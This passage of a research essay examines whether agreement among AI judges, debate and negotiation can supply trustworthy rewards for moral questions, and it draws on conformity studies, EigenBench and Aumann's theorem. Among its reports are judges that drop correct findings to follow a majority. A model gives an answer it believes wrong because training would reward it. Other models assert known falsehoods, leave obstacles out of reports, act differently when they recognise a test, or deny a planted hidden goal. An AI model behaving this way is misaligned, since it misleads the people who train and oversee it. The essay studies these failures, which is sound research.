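Having the judges look again, with no contact between them, produced about 80% of the rise in agreement. Showing them each other's real verdicts brought this to 92%, and adding extracts of reasoning contributed only the last 4.3 percentage points. One judge correctly found a bug but then changed its verdict, reasoning that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The extracts were at most 400 characters long, so fuller arguments might have had more effect.

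The random verdicts are only limited evidence of copying. Shu reports that 89.5% of changes in that version went towards the random majority, but each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so nearly 99% of the random majorities favoured "correct". A judge that moved to "correct" for any other reason would also have counted as following the majority.

The loss of disagreement matters even though accuracy did not fall. In the blind vote, the majority was wrong on 24 items, and 16 of these had at least one dissenter. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and every one of those votes was unanimous. If a developer planned to send disputed value questions to human reviewers, there would be almost none to send after the discussion.

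Following other judges can be reasonable, since several competent verdicts on a piece of code are evidence about whether it works. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes this informational conformity from normative conformity, which in people means going along with a group to fit in. It found signs of the normative kind in language models, though what triggered conformity varied greatly between them. Reasoning before answering seems to help. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), it cut the rate at which models adopted a majority's wrong answer from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the extra influence a majority had when it came from the model's own group.

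### Moving past every starting view

Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that a group's views can move outside the range they started in, which would not happen if discussion only pulled members towards one another. In their factual task, three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. In each of five rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbour. In one run, confidence in the correct diagnosis rose to 93%, although all three copies had started close to 60%.

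Pokharel and Dantu explain this by adding a hidden default view, b, to a standard model of how opinions spread. If a copy's confidence is x and its neighbour's is y, then

next x = x − α(x − y) − β(x − b).

The first correction moves the copy's confidence towards its neighbour's, and the second moves it towards the default. Suppose both copies start at 60%, the default is 95% and β is 0.34, about the average the researchers estimated. The first correction is zero because the copies already agree, but the second raises their confidence to 72% after one round and 80% after two.

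This behaviour occurred mainly in Llama-3.1-70B. Confidence in the correct diagnosis rose more than 10 points above the highest starting value in 77% of its runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. The hidden default clearly improved predictions of unseen runs only for Llama. Even so, Llama's groups were less accurate, ending on the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

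Something similar might explain why copies of a single model became more accepting of harm in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment. Each round of discussion may have moved the model closer to a default that its first answer didn't fully express. Nobody seems to have tested this on moral questions. A simple test would be to have one copy reconsider its answer alone for six rounds and see whether it drifts as far as the copies that talked to each other.

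### When discussion helped

The clearest gains came when judges instead read a debate between two advocates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of factual questions about science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single advocate, who might be arguing for either side, didn't improve it.

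Each side had one advocate, so the judges couldn't just side with the majority of advocates. They had to respond to what the advocates wrote, which makes the gain good evidence that reasons changed their minds. When human judges then discussed the case together, their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. These models started far above the human judges, so they had less room to improve. In another version, the researchers told half of the AI judges to hold the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but three other leading models showed no significant gain. Judges that kept the false belief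 may just have been following their instructions.

Discussion among the AI judges helped only when the panel was large and varied. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from five models. It fell from 50.9% to 48.1% for panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, and forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The behaviour of outvoted judges helps to explain the difference. In the panels of seven copies, they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% of the time against 8.6%), while in the varied panels they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8% against 11.1%). Carro and colleagues also gave the varied panels different personas, and those panels were more accurate from the start, so the mix of models may not be the only cause.

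Discussion also needs at least one participant, and preferably more, to have the right answer. When at least one other copy was right, Hao and colleagues found that wrong copies adopted the right answer more often than right copies adopted a wrong one (33% against 24%, after adjusting for how many peers supported each side). In a further test, they set the four peers' answers. Accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer therefore helped only a little, even though the question had a correct answer that the peer's reasons could have supported.

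The evidence that discussion helps on moral questions is weak. In an experiment by Todorov and colleagues, groups of models moved closer to people on two of nine attributes, age and gender. At first, only DeepSeek clearly favoured sparing women over men, as people do to some extent. After discussion, all five models did, and the gap between the groups and people shrank from 0.112 to 0.005. Todorov and colleagues suggest that real disagreement at the start leads to more balanced discussion. But the models disagreed just as much about sparing fit people over unfit ones, and the gap on that attribute grew from 0.032 to 0.095. With only about 150 dilemmas per attribute, some of these changes may be due to chance.

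### How to tell whether a moral argument did the work

Findings about code and exam questions may not carry over to moral ones. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to respond to 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them an argument for a different position. Arguments for a position one or two points away moved a model's average answer 30–50% of the way there, compared with only 7–24% for positions four or more points away. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness, as rated by another model, explained little of this gap. The pattern was largely absent when the researchers repeated the test with factual statements, although they used only 17.

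Wang and Koch also put a model in a group with three copies of itself, which argued for or against its view. The more capable models resisted a majority but gave way when all three copies opposed them. One model became firmer when a single copy took its side. That copy added both a vote and an argument, so this result doesn't show which mattered.

An experiment could separate the two by showing a judge different parts of the same discussion. Suppose one judge prefers the answer telling the man to report his colleague, while four others prefer the answer telling him to talk to her first because she may have misread the policy.

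| What the judge sees | What a change of verdict would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only its own earlier answer | The verdict was unstable |
| The four verdicts, without reasons | The judge followed the others |
| The point about the policy, without any verdicts | The reason changed the verdict |
| The same point, with the four verdicts reversed | The reason outweighed the votes |

Each version needs many repetitions and the same wording in its request, because the wording itself affects the answers. Hao and colleagues found that 8.8% of GPT-4o's answers changed when they asked it to answer again, and 16.7% changed when they explicitly asked it to reconsider.

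Another check is to change the facts of the case. If the judge switched because the colleague may have misread the policy, it should switch back once the man adds that she has admitted to knowing the rules. A judge that only followed the majority would have no particular reason to switch back. In a related test, Carro and colleagues asked their human judges a different question on the same general topic after the debate. Accuracy was 58.4%, close to the 57.6% for the debated question, but the sample was too small to rule out guessing.

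All of these tests require the judge's private verdict from before the discussion. Shu recommends consulting any outside check at that stage too, before the judges reconsider their answers or see one another's. For the expenses question, a developer would record how the judges split and ask people about the case while the judges still disagree.

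## Can the outcome of AI deliberation serve as the reward?

A developer could let models discuss a question and reward the policy based on the outcome. The training signal would then seem to come from several models, but it would also depend heavily on who or what scores the outcome. If two models agree that a man should talk to his colleague before reporting her, that agreement must still be converted into a numerical reward before the policy can learn from it.

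### A reward for reaching agreement

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Qwen3-14B, by having it negotiate with itself. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,100 dilemmas, from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to whether to confront a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. It also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas. In one pair, the first persona always wants the cheapest option and the second wants the best quality. Training on a dilemma works like this:

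1. The policy takes one persona, and a frozen copy of the policy takes the other.
2. In each turn, both propose or respond to solutions. They see only the two most recent turns.
3. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on a single concrete plan.
4. If they have, the policy writes a summary of the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they haven't agreed after seven turns, the reward is zero.
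5. GRPO compares eight such dialogues and makes the better ones more likely. It adjusts the policy's negotiating, not its summaries.

The score measures "Collective Agency", an objective the same researchers had proposed earlier. It combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A two-turn negotiation takes eight model calls (four messages, two checks for agreement, a summary and a score), so eight such negotiations take 64 calls.

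During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. Anantaprayoon and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 compare the trained model with the original and with a version trained for Collective Agency on open-ended questions, without negotiation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the first model in each pair, excluding cases where its choice changed with the order of the answers.

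| Comparison | Resolving conflicts | Collective Agency, conflict questions | Collective Agency, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained vs original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Single-agent vs original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |
| Negotiation-trained vs single-agent | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

Negotiation training clearly improved the model's handling of conflicts, as judged by GPT-5.2, but it's less clear that negotiating was the cause. The conflict questions resembled the dilemmas in the negotiation training, while the single-agent version was trained on a different kind of question. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the parts of their method separately. An obvious comparison would be to train a model on the same 1,100 dilemmas with the same scorer but no negotiation.

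The negotiators don't directly determine the reward. If both accept a plan but GPT-4o-mini doesn't detect an agreement, they get zero, and if it detects one but rates the plan poorly, they get a low score. The method still relies on a single evaluator, which is now applied at the end of the conversation and has to detect agreement as well as score the plan. Any bias it has about what counts as a good compromise will affect the policy much as a reward model's bias would.

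### What does rewarding agreement teach?

A model can reach agreement by finding a plan that serves both sides, by giving in, or by settling on a plan that ignores the hardest part of the problem. GPT-4o-mini's instructions require an explicit, actionable plan, which should rule out vague expressions of goodwill, but the reward does not separately measure how well the plan serves each persona.

The zero for failure can also make the quality of an agreement irrelevant. Suppose that seven of the eight negotiations on a hard dilemma fail, and the eighth ends in a plan that scores x. The average reward is x/8 and the standard deviation is √7 · x/8, so GRPO gives the successful negotiation a push of

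(x − x/8) / (√7 · x/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

The score x cancels out, so a plan that GPT-4o-mini rates 1 out of 5 has the same effect on training as one it rates 5. Such cases should be rare overall, since even the original model usually reached agreement, but they are most likely on the dilemmas where refusing to compromise may be most reasonable.

Fast agreement is not a reliable sign of a good outcome either. The single-agent version needed fewer turns than the original model (1.67 against 2.07), but GPT-5.2 preferred the original's resolutions 58% of the time. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that quick agreement may mean premature compromise. Shu's experiment with code reviewers also showed that models easily reach unanimity without being persuaded.

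One of their examples concerns a therapist whose client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The negotiation-trained model recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, on the grounds that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated" while preserving the therapeutic relationship. But if the client refuses to confess, the therapist still faces the same dilemma. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's and criticised the original for overpromising exoneration, although the preferred answer made the same promise.

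Some dilemmas have no compromise. For *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind extracted 185 conflicts of duty from classic novels and checked them with a logic solver. They kept 156 in which a character could fulfil either duty but not both. On dilemmas like these, a reward for agreement would teach a model to abandon one of the duties or to write as if the conflict didn't exist. A better reward might give credit for stating clearly what each side would lose.

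### When the models are also the judges

The Google DeepMind researchers trained a small Gemma 4 model using its own verdicts as the reward, with no outside evaluator. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of one moral theory, then judged every pair of arguments in both orders, for a total of 56 judgements.

The trained model was more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its moral judgement didn't improve. In stories told from both sides of a conflict, it agreed with the narrator about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). It accepted questionable assumptions in users' posts more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

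Before training, the judge picked the human-written argument that people preferred in 78.5% of the cases where it gave a consistent verdict. But in training its verdicts favoured arguments with words such as "must" and "should", and the policy learned to use them. People may also prefer confident arguments, but that doesn't make the conclusions right. The researchers trained each version of the model only once, though the same pattern appeared in all three versions.

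In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025) spread the judging across a group. They started with ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data. For each prompt, two of the models answer and the other eight score both answers out of ten. If judge k has reputation R_k and gives an answer the score s_k, the answer's overall score is

Σ R_k · s_k / Σ R_k.

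The two answers become a preference pair, and all ten models train on the collected pairs with DPO. The winner's reputation rises and the loser's falls, so a model gains influence as a judge by writing answers that its peers score highly. Each prompt takes two answers and 16 scores, so 1,000 prompts in each of eight rounds require 144,000 model calls.

Jiang and colleagues intended models to earn more reputation for beating a stronger opponent. But their published formula uses the absolute difference between the two models' standings, so, other things being equal, the winner gains the same amount whether it was the stronger or the weaker model. This could help already influential models keep their influence.

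The method was best or joint best on 10 of 12 tests, compared with the best starting model and four methods in which a model trains largely on its own outputs. The gains were large on general instructions, where the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.12 out of 10. They were small on NormAd, a test of cultural norms and the closest of the 12 to value judgements. Accuracy stayed at 68.8% on one of NormAd's three parts and rose from 68.1% to 71.5% and from 70.0% to 70.7% on the other two. None of these results was significantly better than the best competing method.

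Reputation seemed to help, since the score on general instructions fell to 6.17 when Jiang and colleagues stopped updating models' reputations. Yet the correlation between a model's reputation and its actual performance averaged only 0.21. Part of the benefit may have come from how the system pairs models, because it also uses reputation to match those of similar strength.

Variety among the models mattered too. A group of ten different models did 18.5% better on average than a group of ten copies of the best one. But all the models learn from the same preference pairs, and on one measure of meaning, the differences between their answers shrank by about a fifth during training. The method may therefore gradually reduce the variety it depends on. Even this system relied on an outside signal, because Jiang and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best of the ten models at the end.

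### Trust scores and a biased majority

*EigenBench*, by Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), uses a similar idea to measure how well language models fit a written set of values, such as kindness or conservatism, but doesn't train them. A judge model reads two models' answers and a list of criteria, comments on each answer, and then picks one or declares a tie. Each comparison takes five model calls: two answers, two comments and a verdict.

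From many such comparisons, Chang and colleagues estimate how much each judge i favours each model j, written T_ij. Each judge's numbers add up to one. They then use EigenTrust, a 2003 method for rating computers in file-sharing networks, to find scores t that satisfy

t_j = Σ t_i · T_ij, summed over all judges i.

A model's score is the average trust it receives, with more weight on the opinions of high-scoring judges. The definition looks circular, but repeated calculation solves it. Here are three models that judge one another and themselves:

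| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If all three judges count equally, C's score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40)/3 = 0.20, and A and B get 0.40 each. Using these scores as the judges' weights lowers C's score to 0.16, because the 0.40 came from C itself, whose ratings now count for less. The next round lowers it to 0.148, and the scores settle at 1/7 (0.143) for C and 3/7 (0.429) each for A and B.

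If C is a careless judge, this is a sensible correction. But suppose A and B both write flattering answers and like flattery in others, while C is frank. The trust table could be the same, and the method would reduce the influence of the only judge without the bias. The scores can't distinguish the two cases, for the reason given in Afrin and Shihab's proof.

Suppose a developer used these trust scores to weight a reward. A and B each give the comforting answer to the grieving user 8 points and the frank answer 6, while C gives the comforting answer 4 and the frank answer 9. With equal weights, the frank answer wins by 7.0 to 6.7. With trust weights, the comforting answer wins by 7.4 to 6.4. Training would then make the policy more like A and B. If the policy were also one of the judges, as in Jiang and colleagues' system, the bias could grow as training continued.

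Chang and colleagues justify the weighting by assuming that models that fit a set of values better are also better at judging whether others fit them. They doubt this holds for every trait. They suggest that kind models are probably better judges of kindness, but that a plainspoken model may be no better at recognising plain speech. In one test, they had 15 models judge one another's answers to hard science questions without an answer key. The resulting ranking put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. This is impressive, but knowing more science helps a model both answer science questions and judge the answers, and the two skills may not be linked in this way for moral questions.

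On kindness, models' rankings differed from people's about as much as people's differed from each other's. EigenBench also detected the effects of training. A small Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to be loving scored 1,573, up from 1,426 before the training, although instructing the original model to be loving gave 1,579. These results support using EigenBench to check a trained model, but optimising a policy against it would be riskier, as with any panel of judges.

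### One voice for each moral theory

Judges can also represent different moral theories, so that they disagree by design. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) built a reward from consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. GPT-4o-mini, with a different prompt for each theory, estimated how strongly that theory supported each possible action. A formula then combined the five sets of estimates into one reward per action.

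The formula comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It first measures how far apart two sets of beliefs, m₁ and m₂, are:

divergence = H((m₁ + m₂)/2) − H(m₁)/2 − H(m₂)/2.

H is entropy, which measures how evenly the beliefs are spread over the actions. A theory gets less weight the more it diverges from the others. The formula also adjusts for each theory's uncertainty, then combines the weighted beliefs using Dempster's rule, which here multiplies them and rescales the result.

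Suppose four theories put 80% of their belief on telling the man to talk to his colleague and 20% on telling him to report her, while deontology does the reverse. The divergence between the two sides is 0.28 bits, and there is none within the majority. Deontology's average divergence from the others is therefore four times that of each majority theory, so it gets a quarter of the weight of any one of them, or 1/17 of the total. The weighted belief in talking first is 76.5%. Dempster's rule treats this as five independent pieces of evidence:

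0.765⁵ / (0.765⁵ + 0.235⁵) ≈ 99.7%.

A plain average, which doesn't discount the outlier, would have given 68%. A moral theory that disagrees with the other four may account for something they leave out, and was presumably included for that reason. Discounting outliers makes sense for sensors such as thermometers, where the odd one out is probably broken. The multiplication also assumes independent sources, but the same model produces the judgements for all five theories. Different prompts do produce real differences. When Chang and colleagues gave five models five personas each, the persona explained 79% of the variation in kindness scores. The underlying model explained the other 21%, and with only one model that influence is common to all the theories.

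Dubey and colleagues tested the fused reward on small game-playing agents, not language models. In one game, a robot had to fetch milk quickly while comforting crying babies and not waking sleeping ones. In the other, a car had to avoid collisions, stay in its lane and rescue grandmothers stuck in traffic. The fused reward mostly did better on the moral goals than majority voting, the plain average or the highest single belief, but it did worse at keeping the car in its lane. It also led to more collisions than training on the driving task alone.

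Some failures had little to do with moral theory. GPT-4o-mini sometimes classed waking a baby as wrong but still recommended moving towards the baby, because that brought the robot closer to the milk. The researchers had also set clear moral goals for the games in advance. The results show that a fused reward can guide an agent towards such goals, but not what the agent would do where the theories really conflict.

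A moral parliament deals with such conflicts by bargaining. In this philosophical proposal, a person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how credible the person finds it. A 2023 proposal would automate this by giving each theory one model to write answers, another to revise the other theories' answers and a third to score the results. The answer with the highest weighted total score would win, and training would reward revisions that suited both the revising model's own theory and the others.

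That design encourages compromise between the theories, but the designer still sets the weights. The accompanying experiment tested only the scoring, not the revising or the training. Three chatbots saw 40 examples with human-chosen scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then scored 20 new answers. They came closer to the human-chosen scores than chatbots that saw no examples and gave a single score for all three theories. The improvement may therefore be due as much to the examples as to scoring the theories separately.

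### Training on the verdict of a debate

In a debate, two sides argue and a judge's verdict supplies the reward, so the models don't need to agree. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) both use debate in training. The reward still depends on the judge, but the opposing side has a reason to point out flaws that the judge might miss.

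*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when debate produces better reward labels. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic responded. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals did not change the verdict's accuracy. This suggests that the judge gained mainly from a better-informed second opinion rather than from the exchange of rebuttals.

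Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the result carries over to questions without checkable answers, where it would be hard to show that the critic is more accurate than the judge.

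## Do AI evaluators meet the conditions under which reasoners should agree?

When nobody can check an answer, people may rely on agreement instead. If several capable models reach the same verdict on whether the man should report his colleague, that verdict can look well supported. The best-known argument that good reasoners should agree comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, two people cannot knowingly disagree.

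### Aumann's theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior, meaning that they start by giving every possible state of the world the same probability. They then learn different things. Each updates by Bayes' rule, which here means ruling out the states that conflict with the new information and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The theorem concerns the probabilities they now give to some event:

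if it is common knowledge that Alice's probability is p and Bob's is q, then p = q.

Something is common knowledge between two reasoners if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Honesty matters because opinions usually become common knowledge through announcements, and an announcement that might be a lie doesn't reveal the speaker's opinion.

Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, gives a short proof of the theorem. Alice's information divides the possible states into cells. She knows which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within it apart. Bob has his own cells. They have common knowledge that the true state lies in a set S, which consists of whole cells of Alice's and also of whole cells of Bob's. If Alice's probability for an event is common knowledge and equals p, it must be p in every one of her cells in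 S, so the event's probability over all of S is also p. If Bob's probability is common knowledge and equals q, then by the same reasoning the probability over S is q. Alice and Bob share a prior, so they assign the event the same probability over S, and p equals q.

### Four announcements about a dinner

A version of a standard example shows how two people can reach agreement by announcing only their probabilities. Alice and Bob are auditors checking a colleague's expense claim for one dinner on a nine-day trip. The dinner is equally likely to have been on any of the nine days. The claim was improper only if the dinner was on day 3 or 4, when her hosts paid for meals.

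Alice has seen the name of the hotel, which shows whether the dinner was on days 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob has seen the currency, which shows whether it was on days 1–4, days 5–8 or day 9. Each knows what kind of evidence the other has, but not what it showed. The dinner was in fact on day 1.

| Speaker | Probability that the claim was improper | Days the speaker thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 33% | 1, 2, 3 |
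| Bob | 50% | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Alice | 33% | 1, 2, 3 |
| Bob | 33% | 1, 2, 3 |

Alice's first announcement rules out days 7–9, since she would have said 0% if the dinner had been on one of them, but Bob had already ruled those days out. From his 50%, she can infer that the dinner was on days 1–4, which she already knew, so she repeats her 33%. Bob can now rule out day 4, because if the dinner had been that day, Alice would have started with days 4–6, narrowed them to day 4 after hearing his 50%, and said 100%. His estimate therefore falls to 33%.

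Aaronson credits the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis with showing that such an exchange always ends in agreement if there are finitely many states. But the agreed figure doesn't always reflect all the evidence. Suppose Alice sees one coin toss, Bob sees another, and the question is whether the tosses match. Both say 50% however many times they repeat the exchange, although their combined evidence would settle the question.

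In an earlier paper from 2004, Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long the conversation might take. For two agents with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

1 / (δ · ε²).

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 1,000 times some constant. Halving ε quadruples it. The bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know. Two bits per message are enough. For N agents who all hear one another, the bound grows in proportion to N.

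The result covers how quickly agents agree, not whether they are right. Aaronson notes that two agents who ignored their evidence and always said 50% would agree before exchanging any messages.

### Similar training and separate evidence

The expectations a language model brings to a case play a role similar to prior probabilities, though the model has no explicit list of them. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text. Models from one developer may have even more similar expectations, since Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic's constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Askell and colleagues also expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, because its training data contains so much human writing. Two Claude judges might therefore come fairly close to a common prior about what loyalty to a colleague requires.

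Alice and Bob, however, also had different evidence, whereas AI judges usually read the same question, answer and rubric. Suppose two judges start at 50% on whether the padding was deliberate. One sees emails that are four times as likely if it was deliberate than if it wasn't, and the other sees bank records that are independent and equally strong evidence that it was. Each judge is now at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Once they exchange opinions, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. If both had seen only the emails, they would both be at 80%, and exchanging opinions shouldn't change that. The correlated errors that Kohli measured suggest that real panels are often closer to the second case.

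A developer could give the judges different evidence, for example by showing one the company's policy and another the colleague's past claims. On a purely moral question, it's less clear what would count as separate evidence. One judge may notice a consideration that another missed in the same text, and pointing it out can help. But the theorem doesn't cover this kind of help, because it assumes perfect Bayesians, who have already drawn every conclusion that the text supports.

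Judges with different training may not share a prior. Aaronson questions whether people can defend such differences, and asks how much confidence an opinion deserves if different genes would have given you the opposite one. The cause of a difference is easier to identify in language models. Ali and colleagues' models differed partly because some learned from women's ratings and others from men's. That is a reason for each model to be less confident, but it doesn't show which should revise its judgement towards the other's.

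Common knowledge is easier to arrange, since a developer can put every verdict in a transcript that all the judges read. Judges that vote without seeing one another's verdicts don't meet this condition, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree. Even with a shared transcript, each judge has to be able to interpret the others' verdicts. Bob learned from Alice's second 33% only because he knew what she would have said on day 4. A judge that reads "7 out of 10" from another company's model can infer little about what that model would have given a 6.

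### Do the judges report what they believe?

A training episode from 2026 shows how a reward can make what a model reports differ from what it believes. According to *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, a LessWrong post by N8 Programs (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 concluded that the published answer to a question was wrong but suspected that the answer key would still reward it. The model reasoned that training would penalise an honest answer relative to the expected one.

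Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that the model considered a further argument, that giving the expected answer would stop training from eroding its honesty. The model appeared to dismiss this argument but gave the expected answer anyway. Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned and saw no wider self-preservation, but it built a test for whether models protect their goals from training.

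One episode can't show how common this is, and the model was answering a question rather than judging someone else's answer. But a judge faces the same incentive if its training rewards it for matching human labels. Such a judge might think there is a 70% chance that the frank answer is better for the grieving user, and a 90% chance that the labellers preferred the comforting one. Only the second estimate affects its reward. Several judges trained this way could agree perfectly about what labellers prefer, when the developer meant to ask which answer is better.

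Other reports give more reasons for doubt. Anthropic found in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model was more willing to assert claims it knew were false when a system prompt asked for them and it judged the harm to be low. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the system card passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

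Overconfidence can do similar damage without any intention to mislead. Anthropic was surprised by how often Claude Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure of. If Alice's evidence supports 60% but she announces 95%, Bob will treat odds of 1.5 to 1 as odds of 19 to 1, and every later step of the exchange will build on this error.

Testing judges for honesty is difficult because models can often recognise a test. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Awareness may not always improve behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about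 the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

Training may improve honesty. In 2025, Anthropic compared remedies in several settings where models lied, including one where researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Forms of fine-tuning for general honesty worked best. The researchers could recognise the hidden-goal model's denial as a lie because they had given it the goal. To recognise a dishonest moral verdict, they would first have to find out what the judge believed.

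### Evidence or headcount?

A judge that moves towards the majority may be reasoning correctly. Aaronson points out that, among Bayesians with a common prior, an opinion given without reasons is still a powerful summary of what its holder knows. A rational friend's disagreement is therefore worth taking seriously even before hearing the reasons for it. How far the judge should move depends on how much separate evidence the opinions are based on.

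Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the padding was deliberate, which is odds of 4 to 1. Four other judges then vote that it was a mistake, and each was twice as likely to vote that way if it was a mistake than if it was deliberate. If the votes are independent, each one halves the odds, so the four together divide them by 16 and the judge should drop to 20%. If the four always vote alike, their votes count as one, so the odds are halved only once and the judge should drop to 67%. A judge that responds only to the number of votes will be wrong in at least one of these cases. In Shu's experiment with code reviewers, one judge gave up a correct finding and cited the majority as its reason, without considering whether the others had seen anything new.

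Bayesian reasoners also should not be able to predict which way their own opinions will move, and researchers can test this without knowing the correct answers. If Alice expected the next conversation to raise her probability, she would already have a reason to raise it. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice gives them 90%. After telling Bob her figure, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, rather than a small rise to 10% or 15%.

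Language models don't seem to behave this way either. In Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment, all six models became more accepting of personal harm in group discussions. If the ratings were estimates of some moral fact, a Bayesian who knew about this tendency would have adjusted for it before the discussion began. Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o often changed their answers when they reconsidered them without new evidence. Such changes aren't always a fault, since thinking for longer can uncover mistakes, but an ideal Bayesian would not have made those mistakes.

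Aaronson proved that agents with limited computing power can imitate the Bayesian conversation so closely that a referee could not tell the difference. But the computation grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1. He acknowledges that the procedure isn't practical.

### Does the theorem cover value judgements?

The auditors disagreed about a single fact, the day of a dinner. In general, the theorem applies to two estimates of the same quantity, and the state of the world must determine its value. Whether "he should report her" meets this condition depends on what moral judgements are.

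Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view the theorem can apply directly, and two honest Bayesians with a common prior can't knowingly disagree about whether the man should report his colleague. But the common prior has to cover moral claims too. Suppose Alice starts out fairly sure that honesty matters more than loyalty, and Bob fairly sure of the opposite. Receipts won't resolve their disagreement. They would need something that counts as evidence about the moral claim itself, such as intuitions about particular cases, and have to agree on how much weight it deserves.

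Even if there are moral facts, agreement among models supports a verdict only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree on it if it were false. Suppose a verdict has a 50% chance of being true before we know whether the models agree, and they would unanimously endorse it 95% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Their agreement then raises the chance that it is true to 83%. If they would unanimously endorse it 90% of the time even if it were false, their agreement raises that chance only to 51%.

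Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral codes vary more because people live differently than because they perceive objective values differently. Derek Parfit, who believed in objective moral truths, hoped that people would largely agree under ideal conditions. The same kind of argument as Mackie's weakens agreement among AI models as evidence, because similar training text could explain the agreement whether or not the verdict is true. Agreement would be stronger evidence between models trained on the writings of different moral traditions, especially if arguments led them away from their initial views. Even then, the models might share a bias found in all human writing.

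Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes, and what the theorem means for them depends on how they interpret moral statements. If "he should report her" only describes what the speaker favours, Alice and Bob are talking about different things. They can agree on every fact, including each other's attitudes, and still give the man opposite advice. Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes such as approval instead of describing anything, so there may be no probabilities to compare. Some expressivists argue that we can still call moral statements true or false, and they might accept a version of the theorem.

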